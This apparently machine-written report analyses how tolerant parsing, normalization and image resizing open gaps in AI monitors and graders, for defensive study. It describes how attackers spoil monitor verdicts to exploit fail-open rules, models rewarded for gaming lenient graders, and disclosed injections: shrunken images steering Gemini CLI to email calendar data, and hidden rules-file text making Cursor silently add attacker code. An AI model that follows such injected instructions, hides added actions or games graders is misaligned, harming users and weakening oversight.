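# Noise-tolerant components as security weaknesses in AI oversight systems

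## How an AI oversight pipeline reads text, and where it tolerates noise

An AI oversight system is software that checks what an AI model receives, does and produces. A company that sells a coding assistant may run one program that screens the web pages the assistant fetches, another that can block a dangerous command, and another that scores the finished work. Nearly all of these programs read text, and ordinary text is messy. The same character can come in several forms, brackets go missing, and answers appear in unexpected places.

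A *strict component* rejects input outside its expected form. A *tolerant component* accepts such input and guesses what the sender meant, a practice network programmers call the robustness principle. Tolerance keeps oversight systems running on real traffic, but it also means they sometimes act on a guess, and someone who benefits from a particular guess may be able to cause it. The question is whether tolerance itself weakens oversight against such people and against AI models that behave like them, or whether only certain kinds of tolerance do.

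### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and call other software, to read a bug report on a website and fix the bug. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a working pipeline for such requests. The company has since turned it on by default for several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

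Many systems pass a message through a *normalizer*, which rewrites different forms of an input into one standard form before anything else reads it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows two ways of storing "é", and text copied from a PDF often contains joined letters or invisible spaces. Without normalization, a filter that searches for a word would miss some ordinary variants of it. Image systems do something similar when they shrink every picture to one size.

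The agent then calls a tool, in this case a web fetch, and the result is usually the messiest text in the process. The fetched page surrounds the bug report with menus and adverts. Other tools may return a log thousands of lines long, or JSON (a format that stores data as labelled fields inside brackets) with the last bracket missing. Conventional parsing code stops at the missing bracket, but an *LLM parser*, a language model that extracts structured data from free text, will usually produce a plausible record anyway.

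Tool results are also the main route for *prompt injection*, where someone puts text in data so that a language model will treat it as an instruction. For example, a bug report can contain a sentence addressed to the agent. Anthropic's pipeline runs a detector over tool results. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector attaches a warning but doesn't block the text.

Next the agent proposes a command, and a monitor checks it. A *monitor* is a program or model that watches an AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags what looks harmful. Its noise problem is mostly length, since an agent may work for hours and a full record is slow and expensive to read. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar feature in the company's Codex agent, describes a reviewing model that receives a compact transcript and the exact request. Anthropic cuts more, giving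 its monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, partly so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into a bad decision. This removes some context. If the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent got the name from a real query or made it up.

Each hand-over can create a *parser differential*, where two components read the same input differently. A filter may check the normalized text while the agent acts on the original, or a monitor may approve a shortened version of a command that the computer then runs in full.

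### Graders, and the code that reads their verdicts

A *grader* is anything that scores an AI output, using fixed rules, tests or a language model. Much of the literature calls it a "verifier". A grader that is a language model is called an *LLM judge*. Graders produce benchmark results and the scores that models learn from in training. Learning from these scores makes *reward hacking* possible, where a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

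Honest answers come in many formats. One model may write "0.5" and another "one half", or a model may describe the right option in a multiple-choice question without giving its letter. *General-Reasoner* (2025) measured how this variation affects a rule-based grader. Of 50,000 sampled answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct, the rule-based grader accepted 22.2%, and a language-model grader accepted 78.7%. Gemini's own mistakes account for part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

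An LLM judge or model-based monitor returns text, so another program has to turn that text into a decision. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists this step as output post-processing, which includes extracting scores and normalizing labels. The program, more plainly called a "verdict reader", may be only a few lines of code, but every earlier step in the pipeline depends on it.

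Verdict readers fail to parse judge output at very different rates. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.01% of 486,620 grading calls needed the tolerant fallback. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the failure rate under the same free-text setup was about 24% for one judge and about 0% for another. The high figure came from a generation bug, and once output was forced into a fixed schema, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) lists other non-malicious causes: malformed JSON, repetition that continues until the output limit, and refusals. Some judges also returned valid but empty JSON, which a format check alone will not catch.

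Verdict parsers vary in leniency. The one in *SLMJury* (2026) tries six patterns in order, starting with a boxed verdict and then a bold one. If all the more reliable patterns fail, it takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) accepts a range of phrasings but counts missing or conflicting verdicts as invalid and never infers a verdict from free prose. *JudgeSense* (2026) puts malformed output in a separate category instead of assigning it the nearest label. Strict parsing can be hard to maintain. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) loosened its parser to avoid excluding a state-of-the-art model that kept omitting closing brackets.

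Code that reads verdicts makes mistakes even without an attacker. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) records a pilot run in which the judge appeared to return 190 verdicts of CORRECT and none of INCORRECT, because the code searched for the string "CORRECT" first and "INCORRECT" contains it. The researchers noticed only because a very small model had scored 100% on trivia questions. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which the code matched too rigidly. It looked for a safety model's verdict at the first position of the output, but the model had put a line break there, so the code reported a block rate of zero for a model that blocks almost everything.

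### Why "false positive" is a trap

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" have opposite meanings for monitors and graders. For a monitor, a "positive" is an alarm, so Anthropic defines the false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that its monitor lets through, and the false-positive rate as the share of harmless actions that it blocks. For a grader, a "positive" is a pass, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

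False-positive rates for monitors and graders are easy to confuse because they measure different kinds of error. Anthropic's full pipeline had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, and each of those errors was an interruption. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, cites an LLM grader with a false-positive rate of 33.6% on a set of mathematics problems, where each error was a wrong answer marked right. The corresponding monitor error is the false negative, whose rate was 17% in Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions.

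For both graders and monitors, *wrong acceptance* means letting through what the component should have stopped, and *wrong rejection* means stopping what it should have let through. An attacker usually wants a wrong acceptance. Tolerance exists to reduce wrong rejections, the errors that honest users mostly suffer from.

### Accidental noise and chosen noise

A designer who makes a component tolerate errors assumes that its corrections will usually be right. If nearly every verdict with a missing bracket is otherwise sound, adding the bracket gives the right result nearly every time. This works because accidental errors occur regardless of who benefits from them.

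Guessing what malformed input means stops working when someone chooses the input. However often the guess is right in honest cases, an attacker needs only one malformed input for which the guess favours them, and can often keep trying until they find one. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defense and designs the attack against it, can find one sooner. The search doesn't require intent, since training can push a model towards whatever outputs a faulty grader happens to reward.

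The distinction is old in computer security. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham on cryptographic protocols, contrasts Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, with Satan's, where an opponent can alter messages at will. Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Tests on random errors measure how a component performs on Murphy's computer but reveal little about how it would perform on Satan's.

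### When nobody can read the verdict

Sometimes even a tolerant verdict reader finds no usable verdict. The system must then either *fail open*, which lets the input pass, or *fail closed*, which blocks it.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw, but explains that designers choose it because they want the product to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down. The choice is common enough in AI products. Microsoft documents that when the content filter on its Azure AI service is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and the response carries an error marker. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety model whose free-text assessment goes to a pattern-matching parser. The algorithm refuses a request if the label is "Unsafe" and forwards it otherwise.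 Taken literally, it would also forward a request whose assessment contained no readable label. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, instead rejects ordinary actions if any field is missing or a checker error occurs.

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. It judges every action correctly, but 2% of its verdicts are accidentally malformed and unreadable, at the same rate for dangerous and harmless actions. That makes 200 unreadable verdicts, 2 on dangerous actions and 198 on harmless ones.

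| What spoils the verdicts | Unreadable verdicts | Fail open: dangerous actions let through | Fail closed: harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident only | 200 | 2 | 198 |
| Accident, plus an attacker who spoils the verdict on every dangerous action | 298 | 100 | 198 |
| Accident, plus an attacker who spoils the verdict on half of the harmless actions | 5,051 | 2 | 5,049 |

If verdicts are malformed only by accident, failing open looks reasonable because it avoids 198 needless stoppages and lets only 2 dangerous actions through. If an attacker can spoil verdicts on purpose, the same rule lets through all 100 dangerous actions. The overall rate of malformed verdicts rises only from 2% to about 3%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation.

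Failing closed stops all 100, but it also lets anyone who can spoil verdicts on harmless actions bring honest work to a halt, as in the last row. Login systems have the same problem. MITRE's *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism* describes how attackers can lock out an account's legitimate owner if too few failed attempts trigger the lock.

Even accidental stoppages are harmful, because people find ways to avoid them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that frequent approval requests led users of OpenAI's coding agent to switch the protection off, write exceptions that were far too broad, or approve commands they did not understand. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, the monitor reviewed 720 and denied 7. If 2% of those 720 verdicts had been unreadable and the system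 had failed closed, it would have added about 14 spurious denials to the 7 real ones.

Retrying works well against accidental malformations. If they are independent, running the monitor twice cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.04%. Retrying may not help against an attacker, because whatever spoiled the first verdict is still in the input. Systems that retry therefore need a rule for when to stop. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a check can send the agent corrective feedback, and if the agent runs out of retries, the check permanently blocks the action and alerts a human. OpenAI distinguishes timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action is unsafe. *AuthGuard-R* is less strict about a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping the robot, which its operators can authorize in advance.

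Tolerating noise and failing open are separate design choices. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a tolerant verdict parser that strips stray formatting, finds the first JSON object, accepts variant field names and, if all that fails, searches the text for a permitted label. If it still finds no verdict, it scores the model under test as having failed, so an attacker gains nothing by making a verdict unreadable. The remaining weakness is that the parser may repair a malformed verdict into the wrong label.

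## Theory: why two readers of one input can disagree

Network engineers have argued for more than forty years about how much faulty input a program should accept, and most of the theory of tolerant components comes from that argument. It began in January 1980, when Jon Postel, who edited the internet's early specifications, wrote in the internet standards document RFC 760 that software should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". This is called the robustness principle, or Postel's law.

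### Why the early internet needed tolerance

Different teams were writing programs that had to communicate with each other, and they worked from specifications that were vague in places. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011) describes how engineers from several vendors spent 11 days at the first InterOp conference trying to make their versions of one file-sharing system work together, arguing late into the night over what the specification meant. By the end, most of the systems could communicate with each other, but not all. Fewer of these exchanges fail if every receiver accepts the most generous reading of a specification.

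Tolerance also lets a protocol change. Allman imagines a message format with a spare field that senders must set to zero. A later version can use the field if old receivers ignore it, but will fail with them if they reject any value other than zero. The IETF (1989), the body that writes internet standards, similarly wrote in RFC 1122 that software written for four error codes must not break when a fifth appears.

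RFC 1122 still told designers not to trust the sender. They were to assume a network "filled with malevolent entities" whose packets are designed to have the worst possible effect. But it added that unlikely accidents had caused the most serious problems so far, and that "mere human malice would never have taken so devious a course". Anderson and Needham's "Programming Satan's Computer", published six years later, treats malice as more devious than accident.

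### The case for being definite

The most radical criticism comes from *language-theoretic security*, which treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings that a grammar defines exactly. The program should first check that a string belongs to the language, and process its contents only if it does. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, argue that programmers rarely do this and instead scatter partial checks through the code. For example, they use a simple pattern to match brackets that can nest to any depth, which such a pattern cannot do. Attackers then look for inputs that pass the checks but violate the programmer's assumptions.

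Some languages are easy for a program to recognize, such as fixed patterns and properly nested brackets. Others need more computing power because the meaning of one part depends on another. A length field is the standard example, since one damaged number changes how a program reads everything after it. Beyond a certain complexity, recognition becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can sort every input correctly, just as no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. More testing can't change this. Under RFC 1122, software should deal with "every conceivable error", and Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a format too complex for this is incompatible with Postel's own principle.

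*The Postel Principle Patch* also presents their remedy in the form of a mock software update, which replaces the line "Be liberal about what you accept" with "Be definite about what you accept". Under the patch, programmers should use a grammar to generate the code that recognizes input, and give that code no more computational power than the input language requires.

A good grammar should prevent wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, so *definite* describes it better than *strict*. According to *VUPER* (2026), which presents a parser for a compact format common in network protocols, a secure parser must never reject a correctly encoded message and must filter out every malformed one, including unofficial encodings of a valid message. A parser with an exact grammar can do both. The trade-off between wrong acceptance and wrong rejection appears only when there is no such grammar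 or when senders don't follow it.

### Protocol decay

A second criticism is that tolerance lets errors become part of a protocol over the years, which *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) calls protocol decay. When a program sends something slightly wrong and receivers accept it, nobody notices the bug, so it spreads. Eventually anyone who writes a new receiver has to accept it too, and the specification no longer describes the protocol as it is used.

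Schulzrinne (2019), in *deprecating Postel's principle- considered harmful*, describes programmers testing their clients against a major server that accepts many variations, and shipping as soon as the error messages stop. *Postel's Law and the Three Ring Circus* compares the result to a ratchet, because receivers can become more lenient but senders never have a reason to become more careful.

Thomson and Schinazi think there are only two stable outcomes. In one, most programs enforce the specification, so a faulty new program fails at once and its developer fixes it. In the other, most programs tolerate faults, and new programs must tolerate the same ones. To reach the first, they recommend "virtuous intolerance", which means stopping with a clear error instead of attempting a repair, so that someone notices the fault. RFC 9413 still accepts a protocol that allows several ways of expressing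 the same thing, as long as the specification defines exactly how to handle each of them and each kind of error. *Three Ring Circus* gives the example of HTML5, the current standard for web pages, which documents its lax parsing in this way.

RFC 9413 also lists several drawbacks of intolerance. It can exclude participants who cannot update, and enough exclusion may split a protocol's users into incompatible groups. Rules that are too harsh also tend to be ignored. The specification for BGP, the protocol that large networks use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset the whole session after an invalid update. Many operators used milder responses instead, and a later standard defined those responses precisely. In RFC 9413's example of an entrenched bug, some servers wrongly closed the connection when the last extension in a valid opening message was empty, so clients had to avoid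 sending such messages.

The advice softened before publication. The first draft, *Elephants Out, Donkeys In* (Thomson, 2015), had "postel was wrong" in its file name. By 2019 the draft's summary stated that actively maintained protocols should avoid the principle. In the same thread as Schulzrinne, Deborah Brungard objected that this blamed Postel for sloppy programming, and Andrew Malis objected that the principle lets people upgrade a protocol without a "flag day", when everyone must switch at once. The final text states only that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice "in all scenarios". The Internet Architecture Board's approval of it was "broad but not unanimous".

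Much of this applies to AI oversight, though some parts fit better than others. RFC 9413 applies only where people can update the software, which is easier for a company that runs its own pipeline than it is across the internet. Rejecting malformed input puts less pressure on senders to correct it, however. A developer whose program fails will fix it, but an error message won't get the author of a random web page to close brackets, and a language model may make the same mistake again.

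### What Postel meant

Postel's defenders reply that the critics misread his rule. Levine has always taken it to cover ambiguous specifications, not other people's bugs (*The Postel Principle*, 2019). In a second mailing-list post, *OT* (2024), Levine reports that people who knew Postel agree, and that Postel wanted programs to be ready for "arbitrary garbage" so that they could reject it.

Postel seems to have meant that receivers should tolerate errors in understandable messages, which is more than Levine allows and much less than accepting anything. *The Harmful Consequences of Postel's Maxim* quotes a longer passage from RFC 760, which tells receivers to accept any message they can interpret and "not object to technical errors where the meaning is still clear". That includes messages that are plainly wrong, not only cases where the specification is ambiguous. In *The Postel Principle*,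 Haverty (2019), who sat on the internet's architecture board with Postel, remembers arguing several times, unsuccessfully, that people should fix bugs instead of hiding them behind "be liberal".

Allman argues that engineers should apply the principle "in moderation". A mail server can safely accept lines longer than the standard allows, but software that checks digital certificates should reject any character that doesn't belong in a certificate, because it may be part of an attack. Allman also complains about websites that refuse email addresses containing a plus sign, which are valid. Sassaman and colleagues agree with most of this but think moderation is possible only for simple formats, where one can tell what an error might turn a message into.

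All sides accept some version of the condition that a faulty message's meaning must still be clear. RFC 760 assumes a single receiver, for whom the meaning is either clear or not. In a pipeline with several receivers, each can find a faulty message clear but interpret it differently from the others.

### Two servers, one request

The classic case comes from large websites, where a front-end server often receives visitors' requests and passes them to a back-end server, one after another on the same connection. Both servers must agree on where each request ends. PortSwigger's *HTTP request smuggling* describes two ways to mark the end in version 1 of the web protocol. One header gives the length of the request's body in bytes. Another indicates that the body will arrive in chunks, ending with an empty chunk.

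An attacker can send a request in which both headers appear and contradict each other. If the front end follows one and the back end follows the other, some bytes are left over, and the back end treats them as the start of the next request. The attacker has then written the start of a request that the front end never examined as a request. The current standard forbids senders to use both headers together, but an attacker can ignore that rule.

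*Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves that parsers in its model can disagree about where a request ends only if the request uses both standard headers for marking its end. Servers can therefore remove this ambiguity by rejecting requests that use both. Tolerant parsing has often let such ambiguities persist. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 715 vulnerabilities in this class, and one entry, for the Puma web server, gives "lenient parsing" as the cause of three separate flaws.

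This is a parser differential. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, sorts 18 examples into eight categories by root cause.

| Cause | One of the examples |
|---|---|
| Programming bug | Android's verifier misread a length, so it checked different bytes from the ones Android extracted |
| Ambiguous delimiter | One part of a browser stopped reading an address early and displayed a trusted name, while another part fetched the full address |
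| One format inside another | Two programs in Zoom's chat decoded an invalid character differently, which turned one message into two |
| Different standard forms | Two web servers normalized the same address in different ways |
| Ignored meaning | A GitLab proxy ignored a header that changed the type of request for the server behind it |
| Ambiguous meaning | An archive contained two files with the same name, and Android verified one but installed the other |
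| Human reader | A file name worded like a safety notice looked like part of the PDF reader's own message |
| Ambiguous specification | Developers disagree on whether the host name in an email address may contain an underscore |

The survey only partly supports the critics of tolerance, because tolerance is a common cause of parser differentials but not the only one. In the Zoom case both programs accepted a character they should have rejected, and Ali and Smith find that crafted inputs often lie outside the official language. But a ZIP archive may legally contain two files with the same name, so a parser that follows the standard exactly still has to choose between them. Two strict parsers can also disagree if they reject different things. A grammar would not have caught the GitLab flaw, since both programs could parse the request the same way and still differ on what one header meant. Ali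 and Smith conclude that grammars need to include some meaning as well as syntax.

### Monitors that read a copy

The same problem affects security monitors in general. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) finds it in web applications, network protocols, and programs that monitor a virtual machine from outside. These programs read raw bytes, but their security rules concern what the operating system is doing.

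Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, studied the closest forerunner of an AI monitor, a program that watches network traffic on its way to other machines. Networks sometimes split a message into fragments, and an attacker can send fragments that overlap but contain different data in the overlap. The procedure in the *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980), RFC 760, keeps the data that arrived last. But some real machines kept the data that arrived first, and others chose by the fragments' positions. *Network Intrusion Detection* points out that a more careful monitor can't solve this, because the result depends on the receiving machine, which the monitor doesn't control.

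Handley and colleagues thought that a monitor that raised an alarm whenever traffic was ambiguous would produce too many false alarms, because real networks carry a lot of strange but harmless traffic. Email seems to be different, since Levine reports that mail servers catch spam very accurately by looking for protocol errors, which badly written spam programs make and real mail software doesn't. How useful malformed input is as a warning sign depends on how often honest input is malformed too.

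Their solution was to put a normalizer in the path of the traffic. It resolves each ambiguity once and forwards the result, so the monitor and the receiving machine get the same data. They identified more than 70 corrections for it to make. They also warned that some corrections change the meaning of legitimate traffic, and that attackers can target the normalizer itself.

### A small model of the gap

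The following model is this report's own. It applies the same idea to a monitor for an AI agent, and then to a grader.

Let *x* be an input and *N(x)* the text that a normalizer *N* produces from it. *N* can be any rewriting step, including summarization. A monitor *M* reads *N(x)* and either passes or flags it, while the agent acts on *x*. An input is harmful if the agent would do harm by acting on it. A gap exists when *M* passes *N(x)* but *x* is harmful.

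This can happen in two ways. If *N(x)* is harmful too, *M* has made an ordinary mistake, and a better monitor would fix it. If *N(x)* is harmless, *M* has correctly classified the wrong text, and even a perfect monitor would give the same verdict.

Suppose an agent paints a fence in every colour it reads, and only red is forbidden. Customers type carelessly, so *N* joins letters separated by spaces and deletes notes in brackets. *M* flags any text that contains "red".

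| Input *x* | *N(x)* | Verdict of *M* | If the agent acts on *x* | If the agent acts on *N(x)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | blue | pass | blue fence | blue fence |
| r e d | red | flag | stopped | stopped |
| blue (red) | blue | pass | blue and red fence: a gap | blue fence |
| blue (matt) | blue | pass | matt blue fence | blue fence, finish unknown |

The normalizer helps in the second row, where the raw text doesn't contain "red", but it creates a gap in the third.

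The gap closes if the agent also receives only *N(x)*. Its actions then depend on *N(x)* alone, so harm can occur only if *N(x)* is harmful and *M* passes it, which never happens if *M* judges *N(x)* correctly. The proof holds however badly *N* normalizes, so even a normalizer that deletes half the message would be safe in this sense. But a bad normalizer harms legitimate users, such as the customer in the fourth row who asked for matt paint and doesn't get it.

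The original must not reach the agent by another route, such as by the agent fetching the same page again, and nothing may rewrite the text after the monitor has read it. Running the same normalizer twice can break the second condition. Suppose *N* makes one pass through a text and deletes each "ab" it finds. It turns "aabb" into "ab", and a second run turns "ab" into nothing. If the monitor reads the text after the first run and the agent reads it after the second, they again read different texts.

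### Why the remedy fails for graders

Suppose a grader accepts a model's answer *y* if its normalized form, *N(y)*, matches the correct answer. Let the correct answer be 1500, and let *N* delete commas, full stops and spaces.

| Answer *y* | Correct? | *N(y)* | Grader that reads *N(y)* | Grader that demands an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | yes | 1500 | accepts | accepts |
| 1,500 | yes | 1500 | accepts | wrong rejection |
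| 15.00 | no | 1500 | wrong acceptance | rejects |

Any grader that sees only "1500", however capable it is, must give all three answers the same verdict, because its input no longer contains the differences between them. It must therefore either accept the wrong answer or reject the right ones.

Passing the normalized text on to everyone doesn't help here. An operator can change what an agent acts on, but a grader is supposed to measure what the model wrote. A user who received "1500" would have the right number, but the model would still get credit for writing "15.00" and, in training, be rewarded for it.

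*N* itself has to be fixed so that it merges two answers only if they mean the same thing. Deleting commas and keeping full stops would handle all three rows correctly, but it would fail on an answer in German notation, where "15,00" means fifteen. A safe rule has to depend on the notation the answer uses, and nobody can write a complete set of such rules for answers in free prose.

### Predictions, and the trouble with language models

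If the model is right, tolerance should weaken a monitor mainly where an attacker can influence the input and the monitor reads it differently from the component that acts on it. Unicode text and resized images are obvious cases to check. A lenient normalizer that sends its output to both the monitor and that component should be safer than two strict components with different rules. For graders, the risk should depend on how many wrong answers the normalizer converts to the same text as right ones, and sharing the normalized text should make no difference.

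The theory doesn't predict how often gaps occur, so researchers use differential testing, which means giving the same input to several programs and comparing the results. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), which applies the method to a Python file format, describes earlier work that tested fifteen parsers for web addresses and grouped their disagreements into seven kinds. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) tested deployed parsers on the path that an AI agent's tool calls take. It found that 43 of 55 pairs disagreed on at least one crafted input, and that rejecting repeated names removed these disagreements. Such figures show that parsers can disagree, but they don't measure how often ordinary traffic triggers a disagreement or how many of the disagreements would let an attacker do harm.

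It is also unclear how far the analogy extends to language models. A conventional parser has a grammar, even if it is unwritten, and some inputs fall outside it. A language model will interpret almost any string, which makes it about as liberal a receiver as one could build. According to *Prompt Fencing* (2025), language models also cannot distinguish between the parts of a prompt, which makes prompt injection possible. Older web attacks that pass off data as commands work the same way, but there a programmer can define the boundary between data and commands in the grammar.

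This weakens the remedy for monitors. Two copies of a conventional parser will read the same text in the same way, but two language models, or one model with two different sets of instructions, may not. Giving the agent *N(x)* ensures that the agent and the monitor receive the same text, but they can still interpret it differently. The remedy therefore works only if *M* judges *N(x)* correctly, meaning that it predicts what this particular agent will do with the text. Only experiments can measure how often a model-based monitor does so.

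A parser differential usually works every time an attacker uses it, while text that misleads a language model may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers can also force a model's output into a strict format, so the next program in the pipeline can check it against a grammar, but the model still interprets its own input without one.

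## Disclosed flaws: text normalization and image resizing

Security researchers have found flaws in several widely used AI products that can cause a model to receive a different version of an input from the one a person sees. Some come from a cleaning step, as when software shrinks a picture and the smaller copy contains something the user never saw. Others come from a missing cleaning step, as when a model reads invisible characters that no program removed. The disclosures are therefore evidence against some normalizers and in favour of others.

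### How shrinking changes a picture

Many AI products shrink large pictures before a model processes them. Each pixel of the small copy represents a block of pixels in the original, and the resizing method determines its colour. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from the block and discards the rest. Bilinear and bicubic resizing average several nearby pixels, weighting some much more heavily than others.

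Suppose, for illustration, that a block of four pixels has brightness values of 100, 0, 100 and 100, where 0 is black and 100 is white. At full size, the eye blends them into a light grey of about 75, but the small copy may look quite different.

| Resizing rule | Calculation | New pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the second pixel | 0 | black |
| Weighted average that favours the second pixel | 0.1 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 | dark grey |
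| Plain average of all four | 300 ÷ 4 = 75 | light grey |

Basic bicubic resizing calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones. If it shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones, so 48 of them have no effect unless the software adds smoothing. Someone who knows which pixels affect the result most can darken only those. An area that looks light at full size then turns dark when the software shrinks it, and a pattern of such areas can form letters.

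The weakness is older than today's AI assistants. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) warned that an image could look completely different once resized for a vision system, and that the default settings of some common systems were vulnerable. Attackers could use this to fool an image classifier or corrupt its training data. Once models could read and follow text, the hidden image could also contain an instruction.

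*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 disclosure by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes such an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploads a picture that looks harmless, but the shrunken copy contains instructions. In the demonstration, the model followed them and used Zapier, a service that connects programs, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every tool call automatically, so nobody had to confirm the email. The theft depended on this automatic approval as well as on the resizing, which hid the instructions from the user.

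The technique also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workspace for developers) and Genspark, another AI product. Gemini CLI showed no preview. Vertex AI Studio was arguably worse because it showed the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

An attacker has to tailor the image to the product, because software libraries implement the same resizing method differently. Trail of Bits identified each product's implementation by sending it test images, such as checkerboards and slanted edges. The differences make the attack harder to carry out at random, but they wouldn't stop an adaptive attacker, who can run the same tests.

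To fix the resizing itself, Trail of Bits would prefer that products stop shrinking pictures and limit the size of uploads. That replaces a tolerant component with a strict one and inconveniences people with large photos. If a product must shrink pictures, it should show the user the copy that the model will read, including in command-line tools. But a preview helps only if somebody looks at it, and an agent may collect pictures while nobody is watching. The firm considers it a stronger defense to require explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. It advises against just looking for the least vulnerable resizing method, since attacks aren't limited to the three common methods.

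### What Unicode normalization changes

People also expect too much of text normalization, whose standard forms leave many deceptive characters unchanged. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, based on two kinds of equivalence between characters.

*Canonical equivalence* covers different ways of storing the same character, which should always look and behave alike. For example, a file can store "Ç" as one character or as a "C" followed by a cedilla. *Compatibility equivalence* is looser and includes variants that may look different, such as a superscript 5 or a circled 1. The forms NFC and NFD merge only canonical equivalents, while NFKC and NFKD merge both kinds. Forms ending in C store accented letters whole where possible, and forms ending in D store them in parts.

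None of the four merges a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, because they are different letters. None of the four removes *tag characters* either, which are invisible copies of the basic Latin letters and punctuation that Unicode originally provided for marking a text's language. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that even NFKC leaves these in place, so a program has to remove them explicitly.

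The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes a separate procedure for look-alikes. In its basic form, the procedure splits characters into their parts, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative for its look-alikes, and then splits the result again. Two strings are confusable if this produces the same output for both. For right-to-left text, the procedure first puts the characters in the order a screen would display them.

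| Difference between two texts | NFC and NFD | NFKC and NFKD | Look-alike comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ç" stored as one character or two | merge | merge | merges |
| Ordinary 5 and superscript 5 | leave | merge | depends on its table of look-alikes |
| Latin "a" and Cyrillic "a" | leave | leave | merges |
| Tag characters present or absent | leave | leave | removes them |

Normalization that merges more characters also loses more meaning. NFKC turns 2⁵ (32) into 25, which also matters when graders normalize answers. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting text to capitals, which is useful for some comparisons but changes the text.

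The look-alike comparison is even less suitable as a general cleaning step. Its output is for comparing strings, and the Unicode Consortium says not to display it. Many ordinary Latin and Cyrillic words also have a look-alike in the other alphabet, so a filter that flagged all of them would produce many false alarms. Context helps reduce these, since a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" would be normal in a Cyrillic web address but suspicious in one ending in ".com".

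Even invisible characters can be necessary. In Persian, an invisible character that stops two letters from joining can turn the word for "names" into "a letter". Sinhala uses another invisible character in the normal spelling of "Sri Lanka". The Consortium permits such characters in names and other identifiers only in the contexts where a language needs them. A developer who deletes every invisible character may notice no harm in English and still damage text in other languages.

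### Text that only the model reads

In January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could read instructions written in tag characters. Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company, warned that such text might also escape monitoring systems that handle Unicode poorly. A screen works much like a normalizer because it drops the hidden characters, so in terms of the earlier model, the human reviewer reads *N(x)* while the agent acts on *x*.

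Configuration files for coding assistants, often called rules files, are a convenient place for an attacker to put such text. They describe how a team wants its code written, and developers share them and seldom examine them as closely as code. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, put hidden instructions in a rules file and asked the coding assistant Cursor for a simple web page. The page it wrote loaded a program from an attacker's site, and Cursor's reply didn't mention the addition. The instructions were also invisible in GitHub's review screen for proposed changes. Once a team accepted the file, it could affect everyone who used the assistant on that project, and it often survived when other developers copied the project.

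Cursor replied in March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to this after receiving more details. GitHub also replied that users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. But users had no practical way to review text they couldn't see, at least on GitHub's review screen. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) began to display a warning when a file contains hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises reviewers to open such a file in an editor that shows the hidden characters and check whether they are needed. This serves the same purpose for text as previewing the shrunken picture does for images.

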